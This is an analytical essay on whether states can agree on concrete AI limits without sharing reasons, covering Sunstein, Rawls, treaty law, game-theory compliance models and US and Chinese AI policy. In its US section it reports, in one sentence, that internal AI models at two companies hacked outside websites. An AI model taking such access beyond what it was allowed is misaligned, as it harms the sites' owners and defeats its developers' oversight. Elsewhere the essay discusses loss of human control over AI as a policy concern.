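# Agreeing on AI safety rules without agreeing on why

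## Agreeing on a rule while disagreeing about the reason

An incompletely theorized agreement is an agreement on a rule or a result among parties who do not share the deeper reasons for it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) to explain how judges who disagree about justice still decide cases together. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied it to governments, which disagree about what makes AI dangerous. One government may fear most that people will lose control of very capable systems, another that a rival will arm itself with them. Settling that question could take a long time, so these writers suggest that governments might leave it open and still agree that certain things must not be done.

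"Reason" here means whatever leads a party to accept a rule, whether that is a moral conviction, a calculation of its own interests or a forecast of what AI will do.

### How judges agree

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a Harvard Law Review article, Sunstein (1995) starts from the ordinary work of courts. Judges disagree about liberty, equality and property as sharply as other citizens do, but they have many cases to decide and little time for each, and they must keep working together. They cannot wait to resolve their philosophical disagreements before reaching a verdict. According to Sunstein, they therefore agree on the result and on a narrow explanation for it, and turn to more general principles only when they cannot decide the case otherwise. He draws from this a rule of thumb that people who disagree on an abstraction "move to a level of greater particularity".

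This reverses the common expectation that divided people should look for unity in high principles and work down from there. The idea predates Sunstein. The lectures open with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who held that people agree more easily on intermediate principles than on first principles.

Laws that protect endangered species are a simple example. Some people support them because they believe humans have obligations to nature itself, others because they care about the stability of ecosystems, and others because they hope some obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same statute without conceding anything to each other. But their reasons would lead them to disagree about protecting a beetle with no ecological role and no medical promise, so it matters a good deal whether the statute names the species it protects or leaves that to be argued later.

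Sunstein observes that people may agree that 60 miles per hour is a sensible speed limit, and that it applies to a driver called Jones, without having much of a view on why the state punishes anyone. People who agree on a rule also need not hold rival philosophies. Some have no deep reason for their view, are unsure of the one they have, or find the whole discussion annoying. Most people know that snow melts without being able to explain why, and Sunstein thinks much moral and legal knowledge is similar.

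### Three kinds of agreement

The term covers three different situations, and they settle very different amounts.

In one kind of agreement, people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people remain divided over abortion, and many who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Sunstein points to the constitutions that Eastern European countries adopted after communism, which were full of abstract clauses whose meaning was bound to cause trouble, and to the American statutes that created large regulatory agencies. Legislators could agree that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", but not on what that meant for a given factory or chemical, so they left most of the real decisions to officials who had not been part of the agreement.

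People can agree on a middle-level rule while disagreeing about both the reasons for it and how it applies to particular cases. They may agree that government must not discriminate by race but disagree about the ideal of equality behind the rule, and about whether a prison may separate inmates by race when tensions run high. American free speech law has a similar rule that the government may restrict speech only if it can show a clear and present danger. Its supporters disagree about whether it rests on the good consequences of free speech or on respect for persons, and about whether it protects a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan.

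Sunstein is most interested in agreement on who wins a particular case, together with a low-level rule that accounts for the result. The hardest example in his lectures is the refusal of American judges, at the time, to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected abortion. Some judges might want to keep it out of respect for precedent, others for the sake of women's equality or privacy, and others because they thought that bans on abortion do not work. This kind of agreement lasts only while enough of the people who share it remain in office, and in 2022 a Supreme Court with different members overruled *Roe*.

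Sunstein concedes that "low-level" and "abstract" are relative words, like "big" and "old", so the boundary between an agreed principle and an agreed particular is a matter of degree. The distinction is still usable. A ban on "unsafe AI" would be an agreed principle, and most of the disagreement would remain after the parties signed it. A ban on letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon is much closer to an agreed particular.

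### A commission that gave up on first principles

The most detailed example in the lectures is the United States Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges. Sunstein follows the account of Stephen Breyer, who was one of its seven members and later became a Supreme Court justice.

Some people urged the commission to base its guidelines on just deserts, the view that punishment should match the seriousness of the crime. That required ranking crimes by seriousness, and the commissioners ranked them differently. Sunstein also warns that if one commissioner after another insists that the crime under discussion is worse than those already ranked, sentences will only go up. Other people recommended deterrence, under which a sentence should prevent enough crime to justify imposing it. But nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to differences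 in the amount of crime, and the seven commissioners probably would not have accepted deterrence as the only aim of punishment anyway.

The commission started from the typical or average sentence judges had actually been handing down, rather than choosing either approach. This excluded extreme sentences, and wherever the commission departed from the average, it explained why in modest, specific terms. When asked why the commission had not thought the matter through properly, Breyer answered that this had been impossible because there were "such good arguments all over the place" and they supported different conclusions.

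Two features of the case limit how well it generalizes. The commission could average a large body of past practice, while negotiators dealing with a new technology have much less to draw on. Past practice can also be bad, and Sunstein says outright that the commission may have built ignorance, confusion or prejudice into its guidelines. More generally, agreement about a rule is no evidence of its merit. Everybody can understand a rule that forbids anyone under twenty to work, but it would be neither just nor efficient.

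### What such agreements are good for

Sunstein lists seven virtues of agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason for it. Several are specific to courts, such as the fit with a system that must treat earlier decisions as fixed. Four could matter for agreements between states.

The most obvious benefit of agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason is that people who disagree deeply can still reach an agreement. Sunstein argues that society could not be stable if every dispute reopened the fundamental ones.

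When a court decides on narrow grounds, it doesn't reject the losing side's larger convictions, which may prevail in a later case. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world". In diplomacy, this would mean that a government could accept a limit on AI without admitting that its rival had been right about the technology. The government might find that admission harder to make than accepting the limit.

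Agreements that leave the underlying theory unfinished can also change as opinion changes. A legal system that had completed its theory of equality would have fixed that theory in place, and could not easily have accommodated new facts or new claimants. This flexibility is clearly attractive for AI because the technology changes so quickly.

Finally, agreeing only on the rule saves effort. Busy people may not be able to explain fully why a rule is right, and they can often do without a full explanation.

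Leaving room for change creates a difficulty when a new case arises that nobody foresaw when the rule was made. Lawyers then reason by analogy, a process Sunstein breaks into steps. They note how the law treated an earlier case and which of its features the new case shares. They then look for a low-level principle that explains the earlier treatment, and if it also covers the new case, the law treats the two alike. American law bars an employer from firing a worker who agrees to serve on a jury. It seems to follow that an employer may not fire a worker who refuses to commit perjury, and the connecting principle might be that no employer may require an employee to commit a crime. That principle doesn't depend on a broad theory of the labour market, but it is still a reason, and the parties have to share it. No two cases are alike in every respect, so someone must also decide which differences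 matter. In a legal system a judge does that, but between states often nobody has the authority, which is one objection to applying the idea internationally.

Sunstein developed his account of incompletely theorized agreements for judges and claims less for it elsewhere. Such agreements also occur in politics, as the laws on endangered species show, but legislators and citizens are free to argue from first principles. People who did so brought about the largest American reforms, including the New Deal and the civil rights movement. Sunstein makes an exception even for courts, where he thinks it right to contest someone's deepest commitment if it rests on a demonstrable error of fact or logic. This exception is somewhat relevant to AI because people disagree partly about facts when they disagree about its dangers, although few of the competing forecasts are demonstrably wrong so far.

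### The difference from an overlapping consensus

Political philosophy has a related idea, the overlapping consensus. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can be stable when its citizens hold different religious and moral outlooks. Rawls thought this diversity was permanent, because only an oppressive state could keep everyone loyal to a single doctrine. His answer was that people could support the same principles of justice, each for reasons within their own outlook. For example, a Catholic and a utilitarian would both affirm the constitution's basic principles, each on their own moral grounds.

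In a note to the lectures, Sunstein calls his idea and Rawls's related but "far from the same". Rawls is mainly interested in people who disagree on particulars but can agree on abstractions, while Sunstein is interested in people who can agree on particulars despite disagreeing on abstractions. Sunstein grants that both happen and leaves a full comparison for another place.

Another difference, which the note does not draw, may matter more for relations between states. Rawls insists that an overlapping consensus is moral throughout. He calls an arrangement that rests only on the parties' interests a mere *modus vivendi*, stable only while the balance of interests lasts and "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". Sunstein's definition does not exclude such arrangements, so a government that accepts a limit on AI purely because an accident abroad could hurt its own population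 is still party to an incompletely theorized agreement. That makes the concept far easier to satisfy in international politics, where interest is usually among the reasons. It also leaves Rawls's doubt unanswered, because parties that accepted a rule out of interest can abandon it when their interests change.

Rawls was writing about constitutional democracies with a shared tradition of democratic thought, and left relations between states for later. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) applied the idea across countries in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, a paper for a workshop in Bangkok. Taylor imagined countries and religious communities with incompatible views of God and human nature agreeing on norms of conduct, each justifying them in its own way. People usually look to human rights for proof that the world has already reached this kind of agreement.

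### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. Forty-eight states voted for it and none against. Eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

The best-known line about agreeing on a rule but not the reason for it comes from *Man and the State* (1951), by the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. In a passage quoted in *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*, from the Catholic outlet Angelus News, someone at a meeting marvels that champions of violently opposed ideologies have agreed on a draft list of rights. They reply that "we agree on these rights provided we are not asked why", and that the dispute begins with the "why". Maritain attributes the reply to these unnamed speakers, not to himself. Angelus News places the exchange at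 a drafting session for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Maritain's own earlier account, in his introduction to a book UNESCO published in 1949, places it at a meeting of one of UNESCO's national commissions.

Maritain was not one of the drafters. *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pedro de Jesús Pallares Yabur, 2018) describes his formal part in the process as brief. UNESCO's part was smaller than it had hoped, according to archival research that the anthropologist Mark Goodale recounts in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In March and April 1947, UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires on the philosophical basis of human rights to thinkers, politicians and institutions around the world, and received about sixty replies. A committee of experts condensed the replies into a report, which UNESCO sent that August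 to the Commission on Human Rights, the body led by Eleanor Roosevelt that was responsible for the Declaration. Most of the Commission's members had apparently never heard of the survey. In a closed session that December, they voted eight to four not to distribute the report to member states or use it in the drafting.

The survey itself is also weak evidence. The 1949 book printed thirty replies. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary*, a collection of the survey's papers, adds twenty-two more from the archives, along with letters from people who declined to take part, some because they thought the project misguided. One was Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the time for general resolutions about liberty had passed. Goodale considers it implausible that the survey showed human rights to be universal, although scholars in the 1990s cited it as decisive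 evidence that they were.

The governments' conduct looks different from the anecdote. Eleanor Roosevelt recalled in *The Promise of Human Rights* that the Soviet and Byelorussian delegates said very little when the drafting committee met in June 1947. They had no instructions from home and no authority to vote on an unfinished text, but they accepted that all men are equal and that men and women should have equal rights. Both governments abstained in the final vote eighteen months later.

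States with very different religions and legal traditions voted for the Declaration without sharing a philosophy. But much of what they agreed on was general principle. The right to freedom of expression, for example, leaves open nearly every case that governments and their critics dispute. The ban on slavery is closer to an agreed particular, but few other articles are. Maritain's line therefore illustrates the idea well but is poor evidence that rival powers will keep a specific limit for different reasons.

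### Terms for international limits on AI

The Universal Declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them in international law. Moving from a declaration to a treaty can take many years. The General Assembly did not adopt the covenants that put most of the 1948 list into treaty form until 1966.

A red line is a specific AI capability, behaviour or use that the parties say must never occur. "Specific" is the most important word in this definition, because a vaguely worded red line is only an agreed principle.

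Proposals for red lines often come out of track-two dialogues, in which experts from rival countries meet unofficially to inform their governments. A weakness of such efforts is that experts can find common ground that official negotiators never take up, as happened with UNESCO's survey, though it was not quite a track-two dialogue.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping a rule. Drivers argue little about what a speed limit means, partly because police can measure speed. It is much less clear whether anyone can measure compliance with a limit on AI.

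Can concrete international limits on AI hold when states accept them for different reasons? If some can, how specific must a limit be, and what must states be able to check, for it to last once those reasons diverge?

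## Why such agreements might work or fail between states

The idea of an incompletely theorized agreement entered AI policy as advice to researchers. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) addressed a field that seemed to be splitting between people working on harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms and facial recognition, and people worried about far more capable systems that might arrive decades later. The two groups disagreed about how much uncertainty to tolerate before calling for action and what counts as evidence about machines that do not exist yet. Some also doubted that rules written now would still matter once those machines existed. Stix and Maas suspected that people exaggerated these differences. They argued that even if the differences were deep, the groups could support the same policies for their own reasons, and that policymakers would be more likely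 to listen to a united field than a divided one.

Stix and Maas set two conditions for such an agreement. The underlying dispute must be fairly intractable, either because nothing is likely to settle it soon or because there is no time to argue it through. Both sides must also want to deal with an urgent practical problem. Governments that disagree about the dangers of AI easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, and Stix and Maas admit that they assume the urgency. A government that sees no pressing danger has little reason to sign an agreement, even one that avoids saying why its rules are needed.

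Stix and Maas give publication norms as an example. One group might support norms for more cautious publication of AI research because criminals and propagandists could use the results, and the other because open publication could one day help somebody build a dangerous advanced system. Stix and Maas expected four benefits from working this way. The public would be less confused, and policymakers would receive one set of proposals instead of two. Regulators in different fields, such as health care and the military, could respond better to what are often versions of the same problem. The resulting rules would also last longer, because they would neither assume great advances in AI nor become obsolete if those advances came. This last benefit applies best to relations between states, because two governments with opposite forecasts can both sign a rule that makes sense under either forecast.

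Stix and Maas also describe three weaknesses. First, an agreement may be brittle. Because the parties never examined their disagreement, they do not know where their agreement stops, and it can collapse over a question nobody anticipated. Second, it is a stopgap, which suits an emergency but may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Third, a carelessly worded agreement can become a vague principle. A statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything in particular, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas regard this as the worst of both worlds, since the parties have stopped arguing about principles and still have no policy. Diplomats who must produce a text by the end of a summit are probably at least as likely as researchers to reach such an agreement.

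Drawing on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that misunderstanding explains much of the mistrust between East and West. Western commentators, for instance, often describe China's social credit system as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens, whereas several scholars who have studied it describe a patchwork of separate platforms. Where real disagreement remains, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue, people can still agree on practical norms without first agreeing on values. They suggest that outcomes to avoid may be the easiest place to begin, because every culture cares about safety and security. One of their examples is the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no state that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

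Philosophers of information ethics had already worried that norms with several different justifications would become "thin", with no moral content left, and that they would be fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust when several outlooks support it. Their defence excludes cases in which one culture uses pragmatic arguments to impose its values on another, or in which the parties' reasons have little moral content. It therefore seems not to cover a bargain that two governments strike purely out of self-interest. Their case is weakest on the power politics between states and companies, where rival governments would most need it, because they leave that subject largely to other researchers.

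### Rivals with no court above them

When judges agree on a rule but not on the reasons for it, the legal system still gives their agreement force. The losing side obeys the judgment, and later courts usually follow it. Rival states have much less institutional support. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the great powers in such an agreement would have no way to shut down each other's AI development. They would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

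Yavar Bathaee (2007), in a comment in the Fordham Urban Law Journal, argued that incompletely theorized agreements become less workable the less a court feels bound by its earlier decisions. Bathaee had in mind the United States Supreme Court, which can depart from its own precedents when it interprets the constitution. States negotiating over AI have hardly any precedents at all. Bathaee's remedy was for a court to define what it has decided in particular terms, so that the next court doesn't have to supply its own theory. The same approach would suit agreements between states.

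### Cases the rule does not clearly cover

Eventually a case arises that the wording of a rule does not settle. Deciding it requires knowing what the rule is for, and critics object that parties who never agreed on their reasons cannot say what that is.

International law requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider what it is for. Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they must read the treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and "in the light of its object and purpose". They look for that purpose in the text, including the preamble and any annexes. They also take into account the parties' later agreements about what the treaty means and how the parties have applied it. If the meaning is still ambiguous, or the result would be absurd, Article 32 allows them to consult the negotiating record. When two official language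 versions differ and other methods don't resolve the difference, Article 33 calls for the meaning that best reconciles them, considering the treaty's object and purpose. An AI treaty in English and Chinese would probably need that provision often, because terms such as "human control" have no settled meaning in either language.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a more general version of this objection in *In Praise of Theory* (1997), which defends theory against Sunstein and others. Dworkin agreed that judges need not work out a complete philosophy before deciding an ordinary case. But he argued that every legal claim rests on some principle, which somebody may challenge by pointing to a neighbouring area of law where it gives the wrong answer. The judge must then defend it with a more general principle, and perhaps defend that one too. Dworkin called this "justificatory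 ascent", and thought that judges could not predict when they would need it or refuse it when they did. He also wrote that "analogy without theory is blind", because a judge needs a theory to know which similarities between cases count.

Dworkin and Sunstein disagree less than they seem to, because Sunstein also lets judges appeal to general principles as a last resort. Such appeals are more difficult between states, because two governments that turn to their deeper reasons will find that they have different ones.

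American courts have had a milder form of this problem, because the Supreme Court could settle the disputes that followed. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it struck down racial segregation in public schools. According to *The Age of Mixed Results*, a New Republic review of one of Sunstein's books, the justices did not explain very clearly why, and lower courts and legislatures spent years divided over segregated swimming pools and golf courses. The Supreme Court eventually settled these disputes one at a time, again without giving reasons. The review concedes that segregationists might have resisted just as hard whatever the opinion said.

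Suppose two states agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an "advanced AI system". One signed because it fears loss of control, the other because it fears its rival's armed forces. A laboratory then trains a very large system that only guides missile interceptors. The first government sees little danger in it and doubts that it counts as advanced, while the second sees exactly what it wanted the cap to prevent. A civilian research system that works for weeks without supervision might alarm the first government but not the second.

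A treaty's object and purpose can differ from a party's own reason for wanting it, which answers part of this objection. Two governments can agree that a treaty exists to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if one fears a malfunction and the other fears that its generals will lose authority to a machine. That shared purpose is often enough. If a computer recommends a launch and an officer has twenty seconds to approve it, both governments can discuss whether the officer is really in charge without discussing why they care.

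Careful drafting also reduces the number of hard cases. If the cap in the example applied to every training run above a stated size, nobody would need to decide what "advanced" means. The parties could also set up a standing commission to rule on doubtful cases, and any interpretation they later agreed on would carry weight under Article 31. But developers can get around a precise rule, for example by finding methods that need less computing power, and somebody must then update it.

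States that agree on a rule for different reasons are most likely to run into trouble when they have to update it. Finke looks at how the parties to a limit on training would decide when to relax it. To judge whether they had dealt with the danger, they would have to agree on what the danger was, and Finke lists several candidates, including autonomous AI systems, the failure of military deterrence, engineered pandemics and unemployment. Handing the question to a council of experts would not remove the problem, because the council and the governments might weigh these risks differently. Finke surveyed a range of treaties on arms and the environment and found none that specified the conditions under which it would lapse entirely. Finke recommends fixing an initial period and creating an organisation at the start that will specify the conditions when the period ends. This would postpone the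 disagreement about reasons without settling it, though that may be the best negotiators can do.

### When one side's reason lapses

Rawls also raised an objection, doubting that bargains based on interest would last. For example, a government might accept a limit because it fears losing control of AI. If its scientists report some years later that the problem looks manageable, the government will no longer see a reason to hold back.

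International law limits how that government can leave. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a state generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Article 62 makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the treaty still requires of them. A state can invoke this rule "only in exceptional circumstances", according to *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note from the body that administers the Energy Charter Treaty. A government that had merely become less worried about AI would struggle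 to meet these conditions, especially if it had never told the other parties why it signed.

Many treaties allow a party to withdraw after giving notice. Finke thinks an AI agreement should too, because governments may revise their views of AI faster than their views in other fields. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have needed to put up a leading AI data centre. The law can delay a withdrawal but not prevent it, so whether a state stays depends on what it expects to gain.

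#### Illustration: a weakening reason

In a standard game theory model of that decision, two states choose each year whether to comply with a limit or breach it. A state gets *R* in a year when both comply, *T* in a year when it alone breaches, and *P* in a year when both breach, with *T* > *R* > *P*. After any breach, both states breach in every later year. The weight a state puts on next year relative to this year is δ, so a state with δ = 0.6 values a benefit next year at 60 percent of the same benefit now.

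A state that always complies receives *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) altogether. A state that breaches receives *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.5. A state with δ = 0.6 gets 7.5 from complying and 6.5 from breaching, so it complies. Suppose its reason for accepting the limit then weakens, and mutual compliance is worth only 2 to it. The threshold rises to 0.75. The state now gets 5 from complying and still 6.5 from breaching, so it breaches, even though its rival, the punishment and its own patience have not changed.

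These numbers are invented, but they suggest an answer to the objection. A reason can weaken without ending the rule. A state with δ = 0.8 would have stayed in, and so would the original state if the value of compliance had fallen from 4 to 3. A limit is therefore safer when it leaves every party well above its threshold, because a state that barely gains from the rule may leave if its reason weakens, however sincere that reason was.

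The model makes several assumptions that may not hold for AI. One is that each state knows how much weight the other puts on the future. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2014) drops this assumption and works out the conditions under which full cooperation can still occur. Real governments also have to guess at their rivals' reasons. An agreement that lets everyone keep their reasons private is easier to sign, but makes it harder for each party to tell when another is close to leaving.

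Cooperation in the model also depends on there being no known final year. If both sides know which round is the last, both will breach in it, because neither can be punished afterwards. *Game Theory*, a text from Hamilton College, explains that this makes cooperation pointless in the round before as well, and so on back to the first. Cooperation can survive when the number of rounds is endless or uncertain. This is a modest argument against giving an AI limit a fixed expiry date. Finke sees a similar risk that developers who expect no renewal will spend the remaining time preparing to race. A state might also treat the current year as the final round if it believes that a single breach could give it a permanent lead.

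Clearing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because permanent mutual breach remains an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by complying alone. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposed a different threshold for players who can talk before they choose, and found in laboratory experiments that it helped predict when they cooperate. The result is a reason to think that contact between rivals affects whether they cooperate, though governments may behave differently from laboratory volunteers.

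### Whether reasons matter at all

A more sceptical critic would say that governments' stated reasons are irrelevant. On this view, states keep rules when they would lose more from rivals' retaliation than they would gain by breaking them.

But in the illustration the state changed its behaviour because *R* fell, and *R* fell because the government changed its mind about AI, so interests depend partly on beliefs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a model of two states that each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe in the model. The outcome depends most on how bad each state thinks an uncontrolled system would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. Both states pause if they think it would be bad enough, and both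 race if they think it would be tolerable. In some intermediate cases each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and in others the leading state pauses while the one behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on what they think they stand to lose. They argue that this perceived loss is growing, but part of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which are only indirect evidence of what a government believes.

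Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a compatible result in a different way. They model two competing firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its AI while safety research progresses at a steady pace. When the leading system gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. In between, either is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

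Everyone in this model knows the size of the risk. If two governments estimated it differently, they might think they were playing different games, and one would see restraint as obviously right while the other saw it as foolish.

The same mathematics provides the best theoretical argument for agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason. The formula uses only the value of *R*, regardless of how a state arrived at it. One state may put *R* at 3 because it fears losing control of AI, and another because it cannot afford the race. Both clear the threshold, so neither needs to persuade the other of its reason.

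The sceptic is still right that retaliation matters, because good reasons for an agreement do not protect a state that cannot respond in time to a violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the worry that states would be too tempted to break an AI agreement. It argues that an agreement that is easy to abandon may be fairly stable if the other side notices immediately and abandons it too, because the first to leave then gains very little.

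*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how that protection could wear away. In its example, two countries pause AI development while the weaker one is six months behind, and both keep adding computing power, as the agreement allows. At the start, the weaker country would need twelve months of secret work to catch up with its rival's frozen systems. Two years later it would need less than six, so the rival would have far less time to discover the breach and respond. More monitoring can compensate, but its cost eventually exceeds what one of the countries gains from the agreement, in this case after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

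The figures are hypothetical, not estimates of what any country can do. But Gan holds the value each country places on the agreement fixed in this example, so the agreement fails without anyone changing their mind. In a variation, each country also does safety research that the other can verify. This makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, and the agreement lasts about 25 months. A limit is therefore likely to fail if countries lack either reasons to keep it or the ability to retaliate.

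### One reason or several

A second illustration concerns the objection about lapsing reasons. Two states keep a limit only while each has at least one reason to. Each reason has a 90 percent chance of holding in a given year, regardless of earlier years, so a reason that fails one year may return the next. The limit ends the first year either state has no reason to keep it.

| Reasons behind the rule | Calculation | Chance of lasting five years |
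|---|---|---|
| One reason, shared by both states | 0.9⁵ | 0.59 |
| One separate reason in each state | (0.9 × 0.9)⁵ | 0.35 |
| Two independent reasons in each state, either one sufficient | (0.99 × 0.99)⁵ | 0.90 |

The 0.99 in the last row is one minus the chance that both of a state's reasons fail in the same year, which is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

A rule between two states ends if either one leaves. If each state has only one reason to comply and the reasons differ, the failure of either reason can end the rule, so the difference makes it weaker. A second reason within the same state makes the rule stronger, because it can keep that state committed when the first reason fails. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues are therefore only partly right that support from several outlooks makes a norm more robust. This holds inside a country, where a law can survive the loss of some supporters if enough others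 remain.

The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. If a failed reason never came back, the figure in the last row would fall to about 0.69, still the highest of the three. The first row assumes that a shared reason lasts or fails for both governments at once. If each government could stop accepting it separately, sharing a reason would be no better than having different ones, and the chance would drop to 0.35.

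The second reason must also be independent of the first. A government might keep people in charge of nuclear weapons because it distrusts the software and because its leaders want to keep that power for themselves. Better software would weaken only the first reason. If the government instead gave "safety" and "reliability" as its reasons, one set of reassuring test results could remove both.

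## What governments say they fear from AI

Governments would have little need for an agreement that leaves their reasons open if they all feared the same thing. Some scholars suspect that misunderstanding accounts for much of the apparent distance between East and West. Judging by their main policy documents, governments clearly disagree about which danger comes first, but their lower-ranked concerns overlap more.

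### The United States

The Trump administration's first worry is that China will overtake the United States. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". The summary on the government's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. The plan therefore calls for faster innovation, more data centres, exports of American AI to allies, stricter enforcement of chip export controls and resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies.

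The plan includes safety work on biosecurity and on testing the most capable models for national security risks. The Institute for Law & AI also welcomes a passage on control and on interpretability, the study of why an AI system produces a given output. But the passage is about making AI dependable enough for defence and national security work, which is a narrower concern than people losing control of AI.

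The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the Trump administration's greater caution in 2026 with its earlier hands-off policy. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which concentrates on cyberattacks and on adversaries who steal American technology. It does not mention systems that escape their developers' control. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

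Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version in May. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get "in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). A national security memorandum followed on 5 June. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it directed security agencies to adopt AI faster, ordered an update of the policy on autonomous weapons and made the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for how the forces use AI.

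Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said in June that the country's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he rejected a pause in AI development, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes this remark and suggests that Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's mind or might make no difference.

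Bessent's argument rests on a prediction about China, not on a belief that AI is safe. A pause that each side could verify would answer it if that prediction is his only reason, but not if he wants the United States to stay ahead whatever China does. His other remarks fit the second possibility better. In May, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted there would be any talks if China were leading, and expected to put American values into the rules and "roll those out to the world".

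In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked outside websites. The US government's public response was self-regulation. On 29 September, both companies and four others signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but mentions future laws only vaguely.

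Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "AI". American officials who discuss "superintelligence" with China may therefore mean any AI, while researchers mean systems far beyond human ability, so a treaty that used the word would have to define it.

### China

China's first concern in its diplomacy is access to AI. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size or social system. It objected to exclusive groups and technological monopolies, clearly meaning American export controls. It also asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and called for joint action against terrorists and organised criminals who misuse it.

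China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan. Its thirteen points include safety, but most concern infrastructure, data, standards and help for poorer countries, preferably through the United Nations.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee revised in September 2025, divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and the secondary effects on society. The framework warns about systems that escape human control and models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. At the 2026 launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China set up, Xi Jinping similarly asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", as translated by the Center for American Progress.

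Sheehan (2026) explains in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that Chinese regulators' early AI rules dealt with how AI creates and spreads information online, because the government wanted to protect its existing controls on information. The regulators later applied the same tools, mainly compulsory registration and testing, to labels on AI-generated content, companion chatbots and AI agents. China's preferred domestic remedy is therefore close to the licensing that Trump's order ruled out. These documents do not list the Chinese state's own use of AI for surveillance as a danger.

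"Control" is also an ambiguous word in Chinese policy. For years, the phrase "secure and controllable" has also described equipment that foreign suppliers cannot tamper with or cut off. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has found many different Chinese definitions of "loss of control". So when Xi and an American scientist both ask for controllable AI, they may be worried about quite different failures.

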